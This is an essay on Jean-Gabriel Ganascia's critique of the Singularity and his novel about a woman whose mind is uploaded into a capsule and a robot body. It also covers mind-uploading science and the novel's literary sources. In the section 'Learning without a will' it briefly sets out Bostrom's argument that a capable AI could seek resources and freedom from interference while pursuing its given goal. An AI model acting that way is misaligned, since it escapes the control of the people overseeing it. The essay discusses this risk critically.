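# Ce matin, maman a été téléchargée: Jean-Gabriel Ganascia's novel about mind uploading

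## Ganascia's case against the Singularity before the novel

*Ce matin, maman a été téléchargée* ("This morning, Mum was uploaded") is a French novel about a son whose mother arranges for her mind to be transferred into a robot. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence, published it with Buchet-Chastel in 2019 under the pseudonym Gabriel Naëj. He had already attacked the predictions that make such a story sound like a forecast in his short essay *Le mythe de la singularité* (Seuil, 2017).

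Ganascia, born in 1955, has been a professor of computer science in Paris since 1988, at what is now Sorbonne Université. According to the career note in Visionary Marketing's interview with him, *AGI (General Artificial Intelligence), Myth or Reality?* (2024), he heads a research team there on cognitive agents and machine learning, founded and led a cognitive science interest group at the CNRS, France's national research organisation, and became chair of the CNRS ethics committee in 2016, a post he has since left. He also works on computational ethics, which tries to make programs weigh the consequences of their actions before acting. Writing a novel was less of a departure for him than for most computer scientists. When Gras (2014) interviewed him for *De l'intelligence artificielle aux humanités numériques*, he was deputy director of a research centre where his team worked with the Sorbonne's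 literary scholars.

### Transhumanism, the Singularity and mind uploading

Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. One of its founders, Max More, wrote a "Letter to Mother Nature" in 1999 that listed amendments to the human constitution. As Calheiros (2019) recounts in *Aspirations métaphysiques et attentes eschatologiques chez les transhumanistes*, More wanted to end the tyranny of ageing and death, extend the senses and memory, and control irrational emotions.

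The Singularity is a predicted moment when machines surpass human intelligence and history changes beyond prediction. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in 1993, in a lecture at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He foresaw "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and compared the change to the rise of human life on Earth, as Jeffrey C. Pugh (2017) quotes him in *The Disappearing Human*. Leroux and Larivée (2025) report in *Les promesses de la singularité technologique* that Vinge gave 2023 as the date and said he would be surprised if it had not come by 2030. Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who did most to popularise the idea, chose 2045. Leroux and Larivée add that he has moved his date forward to 2030, but they rely on a New York Post story about immortality, and Kurzweil still gives 2045 in his own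 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

Ganascia has described several endings to this story: humanity may disappear, it may live on as the slaves of machines, or people may move their consciousness onto computers and from there into robots. The third involves mind uploading, the hypothetical transfer or copying of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, which the French novel calls *téléchargement*. As Calheiros describes it, Kurzweil's method is to scan all the essential details of a brain and install them on a sufficiently powerful computing system. Researchers who treat this as an engineering problem call it whole brain emulation, meaning a working model of a particular brain built from a scan. In Le Courrier de l'UNESCO's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018), an issue that opens with an article by Ganascia, the editors judged that science was very far from uploading all the components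 of a human being.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a more modest idea, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual tasks, with no promise of immortality. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) criticizes the literature for treating AGI and superintelligence as interchangeable. Ganascia had already objected to a related confusion in his interview with Gras, saying that people lump transhumanists together with AGI researchers although the two groups have very different projects.

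### Moore's law and the faster machine

Advocates of the Singularity usually base their predicted dates on Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, pointed out that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling at short, regular intervals. The industry has kept up roughly that pace, a doubling about every two years, for some sixty years. Leroux and Larivée, whose paper builds on Ganascia's book, stress that this is an observed trend. No law of physics requires it to continue, and it will eventually stop because components cannot shrink for ever. In 2022 the head of Nvidia said Moore's law was over, and a few days later the head of Intel said it was alive. Each was presenting new chips that fitted his claim.

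If the trend does hold, a machine built twenty years later has about a thousand times the computing power, since twenty years contain ten doublings of two years each and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. (If the doubling takes eighteen months, the figure is about ten thousand, so a small change in the assumed rate makes a large difference.) A calculation that used to take six weeks now takes an hour. But the machine is not necessarily a thousand times more intelligent, and that phrase may not even have a clear meaning. In chess, a typical position offers around 35 legal moves, so looking two moves further ahead, one for each player, multiplies the number of possible sequences by 35 × 35, or 1,225. A thousandfold gain in power is therefore not quite enough for a program that examines every sequence to search those two extra moves.

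Leroux and Larivée also find a contradiction in how believers use Moore's law: they assume that computing power will keep growing steadily, yet predict a break in history. This objection seems hasty, since a smooth rise in one quantity can produce an abrupt change in another, as when steadily warming water boils. But believers still have to specify where the change would occur, and they can't derive that from Moore's law alone. A quantity that doubles every two years is finite at every date, so it has no singularity in the mathematical sense of a point where a function stops behaving regularly. Kurzweil based his date on a comparison with human intelligence. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he picked 2045 as the year in which newly built machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all the human intelligence of his own day. That calculation treats computing capacity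 as a measure of intelligence, which Ganascia disputes.

Kurzweil also extends the same curve back over the whole history of life, from the first cells through mammals and cities to the personal computer. The neuroscientist Yehezkel Ben-Ari, who welcomed Ganascia's book in *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution*, replies that palaeontologists count five or six mass extinctions, at 445, 370, 250, 200 and 66 million years ago and about 13,000 years ago, and that no exponential function fits them. The extinctions show that evolution did not progress steadily, though a defender could treat them as interruptions in a longer acceleration. The choice of milestones seems to be the weaker part of Kurzweil's argument. Anyone who lists the turning points of history will remember more of the recent ones, so the gaps between them will shrink whatever the real pace of change.

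Ganascia had settled his position on speed and intelligence well before the book. Kurzweil says he is only taking up the mathematician John von Neumann's argument about the exponential growth of technology. Ganascia told Gras that von Neumann had instead said that exponential growth in what technology can do does not mean it can surpass human beings. Leroux and Larivée make the same point by distinguishing processing data more efficiently from being more intelligent. Their example, taken from the book, is a program that detects cancer on an X-ray, which only processes medical knowledge that came from people.

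That argument is persuasive against anyone who infers intelligence directly from a transistor count. But Ganascia's article in *Le Courrier de l'UNESCO* contains evidence against the stronger claim that more power only ever gives more of the same. He had told Gras that artificial neural networks go back to 1943. In the *Courrier* he dates the "renaissance" of AI from 2010, when machines became powerful enough to apply deep learning, a technique that uses such networks, to enormous quantities of data. He credits this change with progress in speech recognition, image recognition and self-driving cars. More computing power thus helped an old family of methods do new things. Leroux and Larivée hold that added complexity creates no new properties and that AI cannot advance science by itself. They are in a worse position than Ganascia, since AI's mathematical results of 2026 have made the second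 claim out of date.

### An explosion without Moore's law

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the best-known argument for the Singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), published the same year as Moore's observation. His argument does not depend on a hardware trend. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

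The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He uses AI for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, AI+ for one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ for one as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", which include wars, other disasters and a deliberate decision to stop. He supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably reach AI by a method they can extend, so that improving the method produces a more intelligent machine. He distinguishes this growth in intelligence from a "speed explosion", in which machines only think faster, and notes that either could happen without the other.

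So Ganascia can be right about Moore's law and the Singularity can still arrive. Chalmers's argument does require gains in intelligence to bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligence, and a sceptic should challenge that assumption. Suppose, for simplicity, that intelligence has a single scale. If each generation of machines builds a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the first machine. If the first improvement is 10 per cent and each later one is half the size of the one before, capability levels off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Good's reasoning does not establish which case applies. Chalmers treats such diminishing returns as a serious obstacle, though he doubts that they would set in so close to the human level.

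### Learning without a will

Ganascia's deeper objection concerns purposes, and he does not dismiss what machines can do. In the *Courrier* article, he writes that AI began from the conjecture that every cognitive function, including scientific discovery and artistic creativity, can be described precisely enough for a computer to reproduce it. In over sixty years nothing has proved or refuted this conjecture, which he calls open and fertile. He also grants that machines already exceed our cognitive faculties in most fields.

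Ganascia denies that any of this gives a machine goals of its own. A learning program rewrites itself based on its observations, but this changes only how it pursues the goal its makers set. He therefore grants machines technical autonomy, meaning an unbroken chain of material causes from the intake of information to the decision. But he thinks they lack moral autonomy, because they have no will and remain subject to the objectives we have set. He concludes that they pose no existential risk to humanity.

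Ganascia's conclusion goes further than his premise supports. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whom Ganascia's publisher names beside Kurzweil as a "techno-guru", argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine could be dangerous while faithfully pursuing the goal people gave it. Resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable enough system has reason to seek both. In a harmless example, a chess program goes after the opponent's queen without being told to, because that helps it win. Ganascia concedes in the same article that machines sometimes confuse and mislead us in the heat of the action. His argument does count against the rebellious robot of the films, which wakes up and decides that it hates its masters. It does not rule out Bostrom's machine, which could be dangerous without any such awakening, or Good's, whose builders can simply give it the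 task of designing a better machine.

### The likeness to a religion

Seuil's summary of Ganascia's book calls the Singularity a *nouveau millénarisme*, a new form of the belief that history will soon end and a perfect age begin. Ben-Ari was particularly struck by Ganascia's parallel between the Singularity and the monotheistic religions, with their faith in a better world. De Rosnay (2015) had already made a similar comparison in the French magazine *L'Obs*, calling the Singularity a quasi-religious myth with echoes of the apocalypse and the last judgment.

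Critics often narrow the comparison to Gnosticism, a group of religious movements of the first centuries AD. Gnostics believed that something divine is held captive in the human body, inside the larger prison of the Earth, and that secret knowledge (*gnosis* in Greek) can free it to return to the realm of light. Someone who hopes to leave the body behind on an operating table sounds like their heir. Burdett and Leung, in *The Machine in the Ghost*, find gnostic overtones in the transhumanist idea that reality is fundamentally information, and object that it devalues physical existence. Pugh argues more carefully that transhumanists share the Gnostic expectation that everything ends in an escape from the body, though they do not believe in a divine spirit within.

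Stanislas Deprez, in *Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?*, applied the philosopher Hans Jonas's definition of gnosis to both the rejection of the body and the Singularity. He concluded that religious terms suit transhumanism but that the gnosis label is hard to maintain. He suggests a different ancestor, Joachim of Fiore, the twelfth-century abbot who expected a new age of the Spirit within history. Joachim's view seems closer to that of people who put a date on the Singularity, since the Gnostics hoped to get out of the world and had little interest in its next period. Calheiros gives another reason for caution about the label, which is that most transhumanists imagine a body improved by machinery, and fewer want to abolish the biological body altogether. She also traces Kurzweil's scheme of cosmic evolution to the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought that evolution was moving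 towards a divine end point, but she still finds it reductive to call transhumanism a religion of technology.

Ganascia returned to this subject after the novel in "Transhumanisme cybernétique et transcendance", a chapter of Maftei and Viart's *Les récits du posthumain* (2023). It appears in the volume's section on the movement's origins, next to a chapter on Teilhard.

Even if the prediction of the Singularity perfectly resembled a religious one, it could still be true. Many religions have taught that the world will end in fire, and astronomers do expect the Sun to swell and scorch the Earth. The comparison with religion can explain why people hold a belief more firmly than their evidence allows, and so why the number of believers should not persuade anyone. Showing that the belief is wrong takes a different kind of argument. Leroux and Larivée attempt one by applying the philosopher Karl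 Popper's test, that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. They object that the Singularity comes in too many forms, with too many dates, to be refuted. This objection has some force against the doctrine as a whole, but Vinge's version can be tested because he named a year, which has now passed.

### Firefighters who start fires

Ganascia's remaining argument concerns the motives of entrepreneurs who warn the public about AI while investing enormous sums in it. Leroux and Larivée credit his book with the image of these entrepreneurs as the *pompier pyromane*, the firefighter who starts fires. Ganascia offers several explanations: an addiction to excess, the publicity that a frightening product brings, and the political advantage that large technology companies can draw from it. Leroux and Larivée add that a company that tells people to fear its creation also invites them to trust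 the company. They argue that it risks little, because if the disaster never comes, people will be relieved and won't complain. They compare this to the alarm over the millennium bug, which is a poor example because programmers spent years repairing real faults before the date arrived.

This argument plausibly explains why executives talk as they do, and listeners lose nothing by discounting an interested party's testimony. But it does not apply to warnings from people with nothing to sell, such as the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom Ganascia's publisher lists among the worried, and it does not answer Good's and Chalmers's reasoning. The argument is more useful as a political one. If the Singularity is inevitable, no company has to answer for bringing it about, but Leroux and Larivée insist that AI's makers are choosing to develop it.

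## The uploaded mother: the story and its argument about the body

Ganascia formed his pen name, Gabriel Naëj, by swapping the two halves of Jean-Gabriel and spelling Jean backwards. He dedicated the novel to a Jeannine Rose who left "too soon", and has since discussed it under his own name. Mara Magda Maftei, a literary scholar at the University of Bucharest, interviewed him about it in 2021. Her bibliography, *La notion de fiction posthumaniste*, lists the interview as "Une conscience désincarnée" ("A disembodied consciousness"), which fits the mother's condition in the opening chapters.

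### Raphaël and Michèle Vidal

A clinic texts the narrator, Raphaël Vidal, that his mother's "excorporation" went well. Michèle had told him this meant carrying the mind out of the body. She called the whole procedure digital metensomatosis, after an old Greek term for a soul's passage from one body to another. He now regrets that he hadn't really listened.

In *Ce matin, maman a été téléchargée* (Naëj, 2019), the reader has to work out the date. Raphaël thinks his mother was born on 10 April 1979. He adds 48 and 21 to get her age, 69, then remembers that she hasn't had her birthday yet this year. The year is therefore 2048, and the next chapter places the events in early March. This fits a leaflet in her mail celebrating the hundredth birthday of Ray Kurzweil, who was born in February 1948.

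Raphaël, who is thirty-three, asks his boss for leave, boards the cat and takes the train to Granville, on the Normandy coast. His mother, Michèle, has forbidden him to tell anyone about the operation, including his partner Juliette, whom she considers conventional and boring. The clinic occupies a former church and belongs to a sect, the Voie du futur ("Way of the Future"). A nurse shows him his mother's body, describes it as empty and cold, and then points to a glass reliquary. Inside is a platinum capsule shaped like a flattened bullet, at most two centimetres across and one high. It has an atomic battery designed to last ten million years, and any attempt to break into it would set off a small nuclear explosion. Raphaël worries that someone will lose the capsule, and he thinks his mother must feel cramped in it because she always liked large flats.

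The nurse hands him a letter that Michèle wrote before the operation. From now on, she writes, she will be only a meeting point of electronic sensors, mechanical effectors and a virtual consciousness. She says uploading will cure her by separating her from nature, and she will never leave him again. But to flourish she needs a new body, a geminoid, which is a robot built to look like a human. He must immediately order the one she has specified, in his own name to avoid suspicion, and have it delivered to the clinic. Then he will take "her and me" home, where the pair will officially serve as his domestic robot.

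Dr Marco Varvogliss, who directs the procedure, is delighted with the result. Raphaël asks whether his mother could one day return to her own body. The doctor finds the idea absurd, because her skull has become porous and the electrodes have irreversibly damaged her brain. When Raphaël protests that the woman on the bed is his mother, Varvogliss replies that she is now only a fleshly envelope and mocks his "idolatry of the flesh".

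The next morning Raphaël tells Juliette that his mother has died. She wants to join him, but he keeps her in Paris by asking her to organise the funeral. An old-fashioned email then arrives from Michèle's address. She writes that she is in absolute darkness, with neither day nor night, that the world no longer comes to meet her, and that everything is behind her, in her memory. She begs her son for a word to prove that something else still exists. He answers at once, but his message is returned because the recipient is unknown, with a notice that new arrivals usually wait forty days for full registration. Back at the clinic, he learns that technicians have moved the capsule under the church's dome and are connecting it to temporary sensors.

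Ganascia told Visionary Marketing that Michèle chose the most beautiful body possible, that of a sex robot, and that her son finds this very disconcerting. Raphaël had the exact references in his safe before the operation, so her choice cannot be a side effect of uploading. In *Aux limites de l'humain*, Tisserand (2023) describes Michèle as a possessive mother who uploads herself at will, and counts the son among the manipulated characters of recent French fiction about altered human beings, in which power does not lie where it seems to. This is already true of the letter, in which a servant gives the orders.

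### Does judgement need a body?

After Raphaël has read the letter, Varvogliss studies the readings on his glasses. He notes a rupture of "somatic attachments", a lack of emotional regulation and unbridled mental activity. He laughs and predicts that Michèle will lose her inhibitions, though Raphaël can't remember her having any. In a footnote, a fictional editor links this to the somatic-marker hypothesis of Antonio Damasio, a real neurologist, and adds that the hypothesis never had much scientific support.

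Damasio presented the hypothesis to a wide public in *Descartes' Error* (1994). He based it on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, who could score normally on intelligence tests and still ruin their lives through bad decisions. Damasio proposed that the brain learns to associate a kind of situation with the bodily state that followed it in the past, such as a tight stomach after a loss. When a similar choice comes up, the brain reproduces some of that state, and the resulting feeling steers the person before they finish reasoning. This learned signal is the somatic marker. The novel's editor mistakenly describes markers as specific places in the body.

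Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues built an experiment around the idea in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (1994). In the experiment, now known as the Iowa gambling task, players draw 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card in play money, but their occasional penalties add up to $1,250 over ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card, with penalties of $250 over ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, while patients with ventromedial damage kept going back to the $100 decks.

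In *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara and colleagues also measured tiny changes in sweating. The ten healthy players began to react when they were about to choose from a bad deck, and began to avoid the bad decks, before they could explain what was wrong with them. None of the six patients developed this reaction, and three of them kept choosing badly even after they had worked out which decks were bad.

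Other researchers doubted that bodily signals guided the players' choices. Tiago Maia and James McClelland (2004) questioned players more closely and found that those who chose well could usually already give a good reason for it. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks in the original task start with a run of wins, so players must unlearn a first impression. When they rearranged the cards to bring the losses forward, patients with ventromedial damage played normally, so their difficulty may lie in reversing a preference. The most relevant test for an uploaded mind is by Naomi North and Ronan O'Carroll (2001), who gave the task to people with spinal cord injuries high in the neck. These people's brains receive far fewer signals from the body, yet they played as well as the comparison group. The result isn't decisive, because hormones and signals from nerves that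 bypass the spinal cord still reached their brains, but it counts against the idea that judgement collapses once most bodily feedback stops.

Varvogliss's inference is also weak because Damasio's patients had damaged brains in working bodies, whereas Michèle, if the copy is accurate, has a working model of a brain and no body. Damasio also allowed for a shortcut, the "as-if body loop", in which the brain represents a bodily state without the body entering it. An accurate copy of Michèle's brain would include that shortcut.

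The story contradicts the footnote's prediction that a mind without a body will lose its emotions. Michèle's email is full of terror and of tenderness for her son. The as-if loop could explain this, but more likely she has emotions because the scene needs a character who can suffer.

### A mind with nothing to perceive

Michèle's message is a better argument for the body than the doctor's readings. She can still reason, but nothing happens to her any more. The nearest real evidence comes from McGill University in Montreal, where William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott (1954) paid students $20 a day to lie on a bed and perceive as little as possible. The students wore translucent goggles and cuffs that limited touch. Few lasted more than two or three days. They had trouble thinking in a connected way, and many hallucinated, even though they could still feel the mattress and their own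 breathing, which Michèle cannot.

Researchers who want to build emulations agree that a brain model alone is not enough. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, includes a body simulator and an environment simulator among the necessary parts. The body simulator turns the brain model's outgoing signals into movements and returns sensations to it, while the environment simulator supplies a world to move in. An emulation could instead control a robot, as Michèle plans to. By this standard, her ordeal is the result of a clinical blunder, because Varvogliss's team woke her before connecting her to anything.

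The philosophers Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli go further in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2011). A living brain constantly regulates the body and depends on it for chemistry as well as information. They argue that any vat able to keep a brain conscious would have to imitate so much of this exchange that it would amount to a substitute body. Their argument doesn't rule out an artificial body, but it implies that emulation would be harder, since a camera and a microphone would be poor substitutes for a gut and a bloodstream.

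So the novel supports the claim that a mind needs some body. Raphaël goes further and believes that his mother needs her own. He tells the doctor he is attached to her body in spite of its wear and its faults. The sex robot shows that this is more than sentiment. Varvogliss treats bodies as packaging that can be replaced with something younger and prettier. If that were right, the choice of robot would make no difference to a son, and it plainly does. A mother's body is part of how other people know her and of how they may behave towards her. Michèle shows some awareness of this in her email, where she writes that Raphaël is no longer her flesh, because she has no flesh, but is still her son.

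### The same person, or almost

Varvogliss promises that the geminoid will be "the same person, or almost", with identical reactions and similar gestures and intonations. These are all behaviours that a good impersonator could reproduce.

The clinic's staff talk as if Michèle's mind had moved out of her body. The nurse calls the operation a migration, and the doctor announces that her mind has come completely unstuck from her cells. Picavet (2022), in *La fiction, guide dans l'exploration des destinées du soi*, connects digital metensomatosis with reincarnation and notes the religious background of the belief that the body is only a fragile envelope. He also recalls that early Christian writers such as Tertullian had theories of resurrection. Tertullian insisted that the dead would rise in their own flesh. Raphaël, who asks whether his mother can have her old body back, is therefore closer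 to Tertullian than the sect is.

If a soul travels from one body to the next, the person goes with it and the problem of identity disappears. Brain emulation doesn't transfer a soul, and a machine that can build one model from a scan could build two. The philosopher Derek Parfit explored this situation in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an imaginary machine that records every cell of a man on Earth, destroys him, and assembles a replica on Mars. A newer version of the machine leaves the original alive and able to talk to his replica by radio, which makes it hard to believe that he is now in both places.

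Chalmers, in the 2010 paper that reconstructs Good's argument, turns this into a case against destructive uploading. If the original survives, the upload is somebody else. Destroying the original doesn't change the upload, so it is still somebody else. If the electrodes in the novel had done no harm, Michèle would have woken up on the white bed, still ill, next to a capsule containing someone who remembered writing her letter. The capsule would be the same as the one in the story. Anyone who thinks it contains Michèle only because her brain is ruined has to accept that her survival depends on damage to something outside the capsule.

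Parfit was willing to accept this kind of result because he thought that psychological links matter in survival, rather than identity. Someone in the future must have the right links to the person now, such as memories, intentions and character, but those links can have any cause. On his view, Michèle got most of what she wanted.

Chalmers is more comfortable with a gradual procedure, and wrote that he would be happy to upload this way if the choice ever arose. Suppose surgeons replace one per cent of a brain each month with a working artificial equivalent, while the patient stays awake and goes on with her life. After a hundred months the whole brain is artificial. No single month looks like the one in which she died, so she seems to have survived. An opponent can answer that many small changes sometimes add up to a large one, and a defender can ask why the same steps should fail if they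 take an hour instead of eight years. Michèle's operation, which probably lasted a night and left her cut off from everything, is among the hardest cases to defend.

None of this settles whether anyone is inside the capsule. Raphaël answers the email "as if" it came from his mother, and later tells the nurse he has received a message supposedly from her. A program trained on her letters could have written it. In Visionary Marketing, Ganascia distinguished three senses of consciousness: the mind that people project onto a device when they talk about it, the ability to reflect on one's own conduct, and emotion, which he thinks is probably the most important. Raphaël's reply might involve only the first, though the drama gives Ganascia a reason to grant Michèle all three.

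This creates a difficulty for Ganascia's claim in his essays that machines have no will and only pursue objectives that people set. Michèle writes that through uploading she puts her will back into nature. If an emulation of her brain worked, its objectives would come from her life rather than from an engineer. Ganascia can reply that the emulation would only imitate willing, but he would need a separate argument for that, because his point about programmed goals doesn't apply to her.

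### Raphaël's decision

Raphaël can't imagine a consciousness wholly independent of a body, and he thinks he disapproves of digital metensomatosis on moral grounds. He finds it admirable to prolong life as far as possible, but believes that conquering death oversteps the limits of the human condition. He also thinks the old would clutter up everything and leave no room for new generations.

Whether immortality would cause overpopulation depends on the birth rate. If nobody died and every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the one before, and the total would never exceed twice the first generation (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). But Raphaël complains at least as much about the position of immortal parents, who could keep their property and authority for ever, however few children they had. His mother intends to move back into the flat and go on protecting him from all dangers.

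His boundary between prolonging life and abolishing death is also hard to locate, since a doctor who keeps adding one more year never crosses it. Raphaël partly sees this. He believes in progress and admits that he doesn't know exactly where the limits lie, so he can't confidently condemn the sect. Torn between opposing principles, he chooses his mother over uncertain maxims and obeys her. Maftei (2025), in *Posthumanist Fiction*, stresses the novel's sarcasm and irony about separating mind from body, and some of that irony seems directed at Raphaël. He treats his doubt as a reason to obey, although it would equally have justified a delay.

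### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Varvogliss's electrodes have no real counterpart. To map a brain's wiring today, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into very thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and use software to trace each cell from one slice to the next. The largest complete maps are of fruit flies. *Neuronal Wiring Diagram of an Adult Brain* (Sven Dorkenwald and colleagues, 2024) maps the 139,255 neurons of a female fly's brain and about 50 million connections between them. In 2025 a team led from the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia released a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

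Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammalian brains. The MICrONS Consortium (2025) mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the brain, with some 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. It had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse was alive. Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a cubic millimetre of human cortex, without such recordings, and the images filled 1,400 terabytes. At that rate, images of a whole human brain, which is around 1.2 million cubic millimetres, would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes.

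Mapping a brain's wiring is not enough to produce a working model of it. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, since 1986, but nobody has produced an emulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The wiring alone doesn't show how strong each connection is or how the surrounding chemicals affect it.

Simulations of flies have been more successful. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) ran a simplified model of the whole fly brain. When they activated its sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which motor neurons would extend the fly's mouthparts to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected such a model to a simulated body, which walked, groomed itself and fed. The brain map used for the model does not include the nerve cord, which contains the fly's leg circuits, so the company had to get the leg control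 from another source.

In 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese partners used the Fugaku supercomputer to run the largest detailed simulation of a mammal's cortex, with about nine million neurons. They built it from data on many mice, so it models mouse cortex in general, whereas an upload has to reproduce one individual's memories.

Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists for *What Are Memories Made Of?* (2025). About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memories rest mainly on the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent chance that a preserved brain's structure alone could in principle yield a successful emulation. The median dates for the first emulations were about 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, 77 years after Michèle's operation. Forecasts this far ahead are little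 more than guesses. Better AI could bring the dates forward, since software already does most of the tracing of neurons.

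## What the novel mocks, and how

### Camus and Blanchot

French readers recognise the novel's opening as an echo of Albert Camus's *L'Étranger* (1942), which begins with Meursault, a clerk in Algiers, reporting that his mother died today, or perhaps yesterday. Naëj keeps the rhythm and changes the event: "This morning, Mum was uploaded. Or perhaps yesterday."

In Camus's *The Stranger*, Meursault learns of his mother's death from a telegram: "Mother deceased. Funeral tomorrow. Yours faithfully." He complains that it means nothing because he can't tell which day she died. Raphaël gets a text message from the clinic that ends with an equally stiff courtesy. It says the staff are expecting him for the "translation", and he complains that this word means nothing and takes it for code. The Church uses the word for the ceremonial removal of a saint's remains to a new shrine, which is close to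 what the clinic plans.

Both sons then ask for time off. Meursault's boss looks displeased but can't refuse two days with an excuse like that, and Meursault says that it isn't his fault. Raphaël also expects his boss, Quentin, to be displeased, and also counts on his excuse. Quentin asks why Raphaël's mother is in Granville when he thought she lived with her son in Paris. Raphaël isn't allowed to mention the operation, so he has to explain her illness, remissions and probable relapse. Two days later he tells Juliette that his mother has died, while the clinic maintains that she is in excellent shape.

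Meursault reflects that until the funeral it is a little as if his mother weren't dead, and that afterwards the matter will be closed. Ganascia takes that remark literally. Raphaël has to bury a woman who intends to travel home with him, so the matter will never be closed for him. When Meursault later stands trial for murder, the prosecutor holds it against him that he didn't cry at the funeral. Raphaël, by contrast, is ready to grieve, but nobody can tell him whether he has lost anyone.

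The second chapter borrows less openly. Its title, "L'autre nuit" ("The other night"), is a term from *L'Espace littéraire* (1955), in which the critic and novelist Maurice Blanchot contrasted the ordinary night, which welcomes the sleeper, with an "other night" that lets nobody in. Michèle repeats his vocabulary in her email from the capsule when she writes that everything has disappeared, that there is no welcome and that this is "the other night". She also applies to herself, almost word for word, his description of a solitude in which "it is not I who am there". The family cat is called Orphée, and Blanchot's book includes a famous essay on Orpheus, who went down among the dead to fetch his wife.

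Blanchot was describing what happens to a writer absorbed in a work. Michèle means it literally, because without a body she isn't anywhere. Readers who recognize the quotation have another reason to share Raphaël's doubt about who sent the email, since a terrified person would rarely quote literary criticism but a program trained on the books Michèle owned might.

### Kurzweil at a hundred

A leaflet celebrating Kurzweil's centenary arrives among the advertising in Michèle's letterbox on the day her son hears from the clinic. It comes from "the H+", short for Humanity Plus. The World Transhumanist Association adopted that name in 2008, partly to seem more human, according to a note to the French text of the *Déclaration transhumaniste* (2009). The photograph shows Kurzweil blowing out countless candles, his face so shrivelled that Raphaël thinks of a mask. Michèle believed in his science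 and his powers, and bought large quantities of capsules and food supplements from his company, Ray & Terry, but Raphaël remarks that the regime didn't really work for her.

The company is real. Kurzweil founded Ray & Terry's Longevity Products with Terry Grossman, a doctor, and they also wrote *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever* (2004). They describe three "bridges" to living forever. Diet and supplements keep people alive until biotechnology can slow ageing, and biotechnology keeps them alive until microscopic machines can repair the body indefinitely. Kurzweil wrote that he was taking about 250 pills a day.

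By this reasoning, Raphaël's joke fails, because Michèle only had to live until somebody could upload her, and she did. The reasoning is weakest at the first bridge. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that reviews evidence for doctors, found too little evidence to say whether multivitamins prevent heart disease or cancer. It advised against taking beta carotene or vitamin E for that purpose.

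Ganascia's plot also reverses a story from Kurzweil's own life. Kurzweil's father Fredric, a conductor and composer, died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil kept boxes of his father's letters, notes and bills, hoping a computer could one day use them to recreate him, and later had a chatbot built that answers questions with sentences Fredric wrote. Kurzweil's daughter Amy tells the story in her graphic memoir *Artificial* (2023). Kurzweil has worked for decades to get his father back, while Raphaël gets his mother back without having asked. The chatbot also shows how much a reconstruction differs from an upload, since it can repeat what Fredric wrote but contains nothing from his brain.

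The novel uses Dr Varvogliss, its mad scientist, to mock hospital consultants. He doesn't introduce himself to Raphaël. He reads aloud from his glasses, laughs the thick laugh of a surgeon in the staff room, and explains a good deal before asking whether Raphaël is a relative. He announces a great step for science and a major advance for humanity, clumsily echoing Neil Armstrong on the Moon. Maftei reads him as Kurzweil's alter ego, and both men do regard the body as equipment that its owner may replace. But Kurzweil, who makes predictions and sells pills, already appears in the book under his own name. Varvogliss is better understood as the kind of man who would carry out those predictions on patients.

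### The church and the relic

The clinic occupies Saint-Paul, a potbellied church with a dome and stained glass, and keeps its name. The Voie du futur bought the church in the 2030s, when the town gave up maintaining its religious buildings. The name suits the business, since Paul taught that the dead would rise with a new kind of body. A bowl of red apples, the sect's emblem and an obvious reminder of Eden, sits at reception. The nurse wears a white cornette, an old-fashioned nun's headdress.

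Several of the jokes depend on French words with two meanings. Varvogliss calls the capsule's container a *reposoir*, an altar where a priest sets down the consecrated host during a procession. Raphaël calls the capsule an *ogive*, which means both a pointed Gothic arch and a warhead, and so fits a relic that explodes if anyone tampers with it. The technicians place the capsule under the dome in a *suspensoir*, a word that sounds liturgical but means a jockstrap in everyday French.

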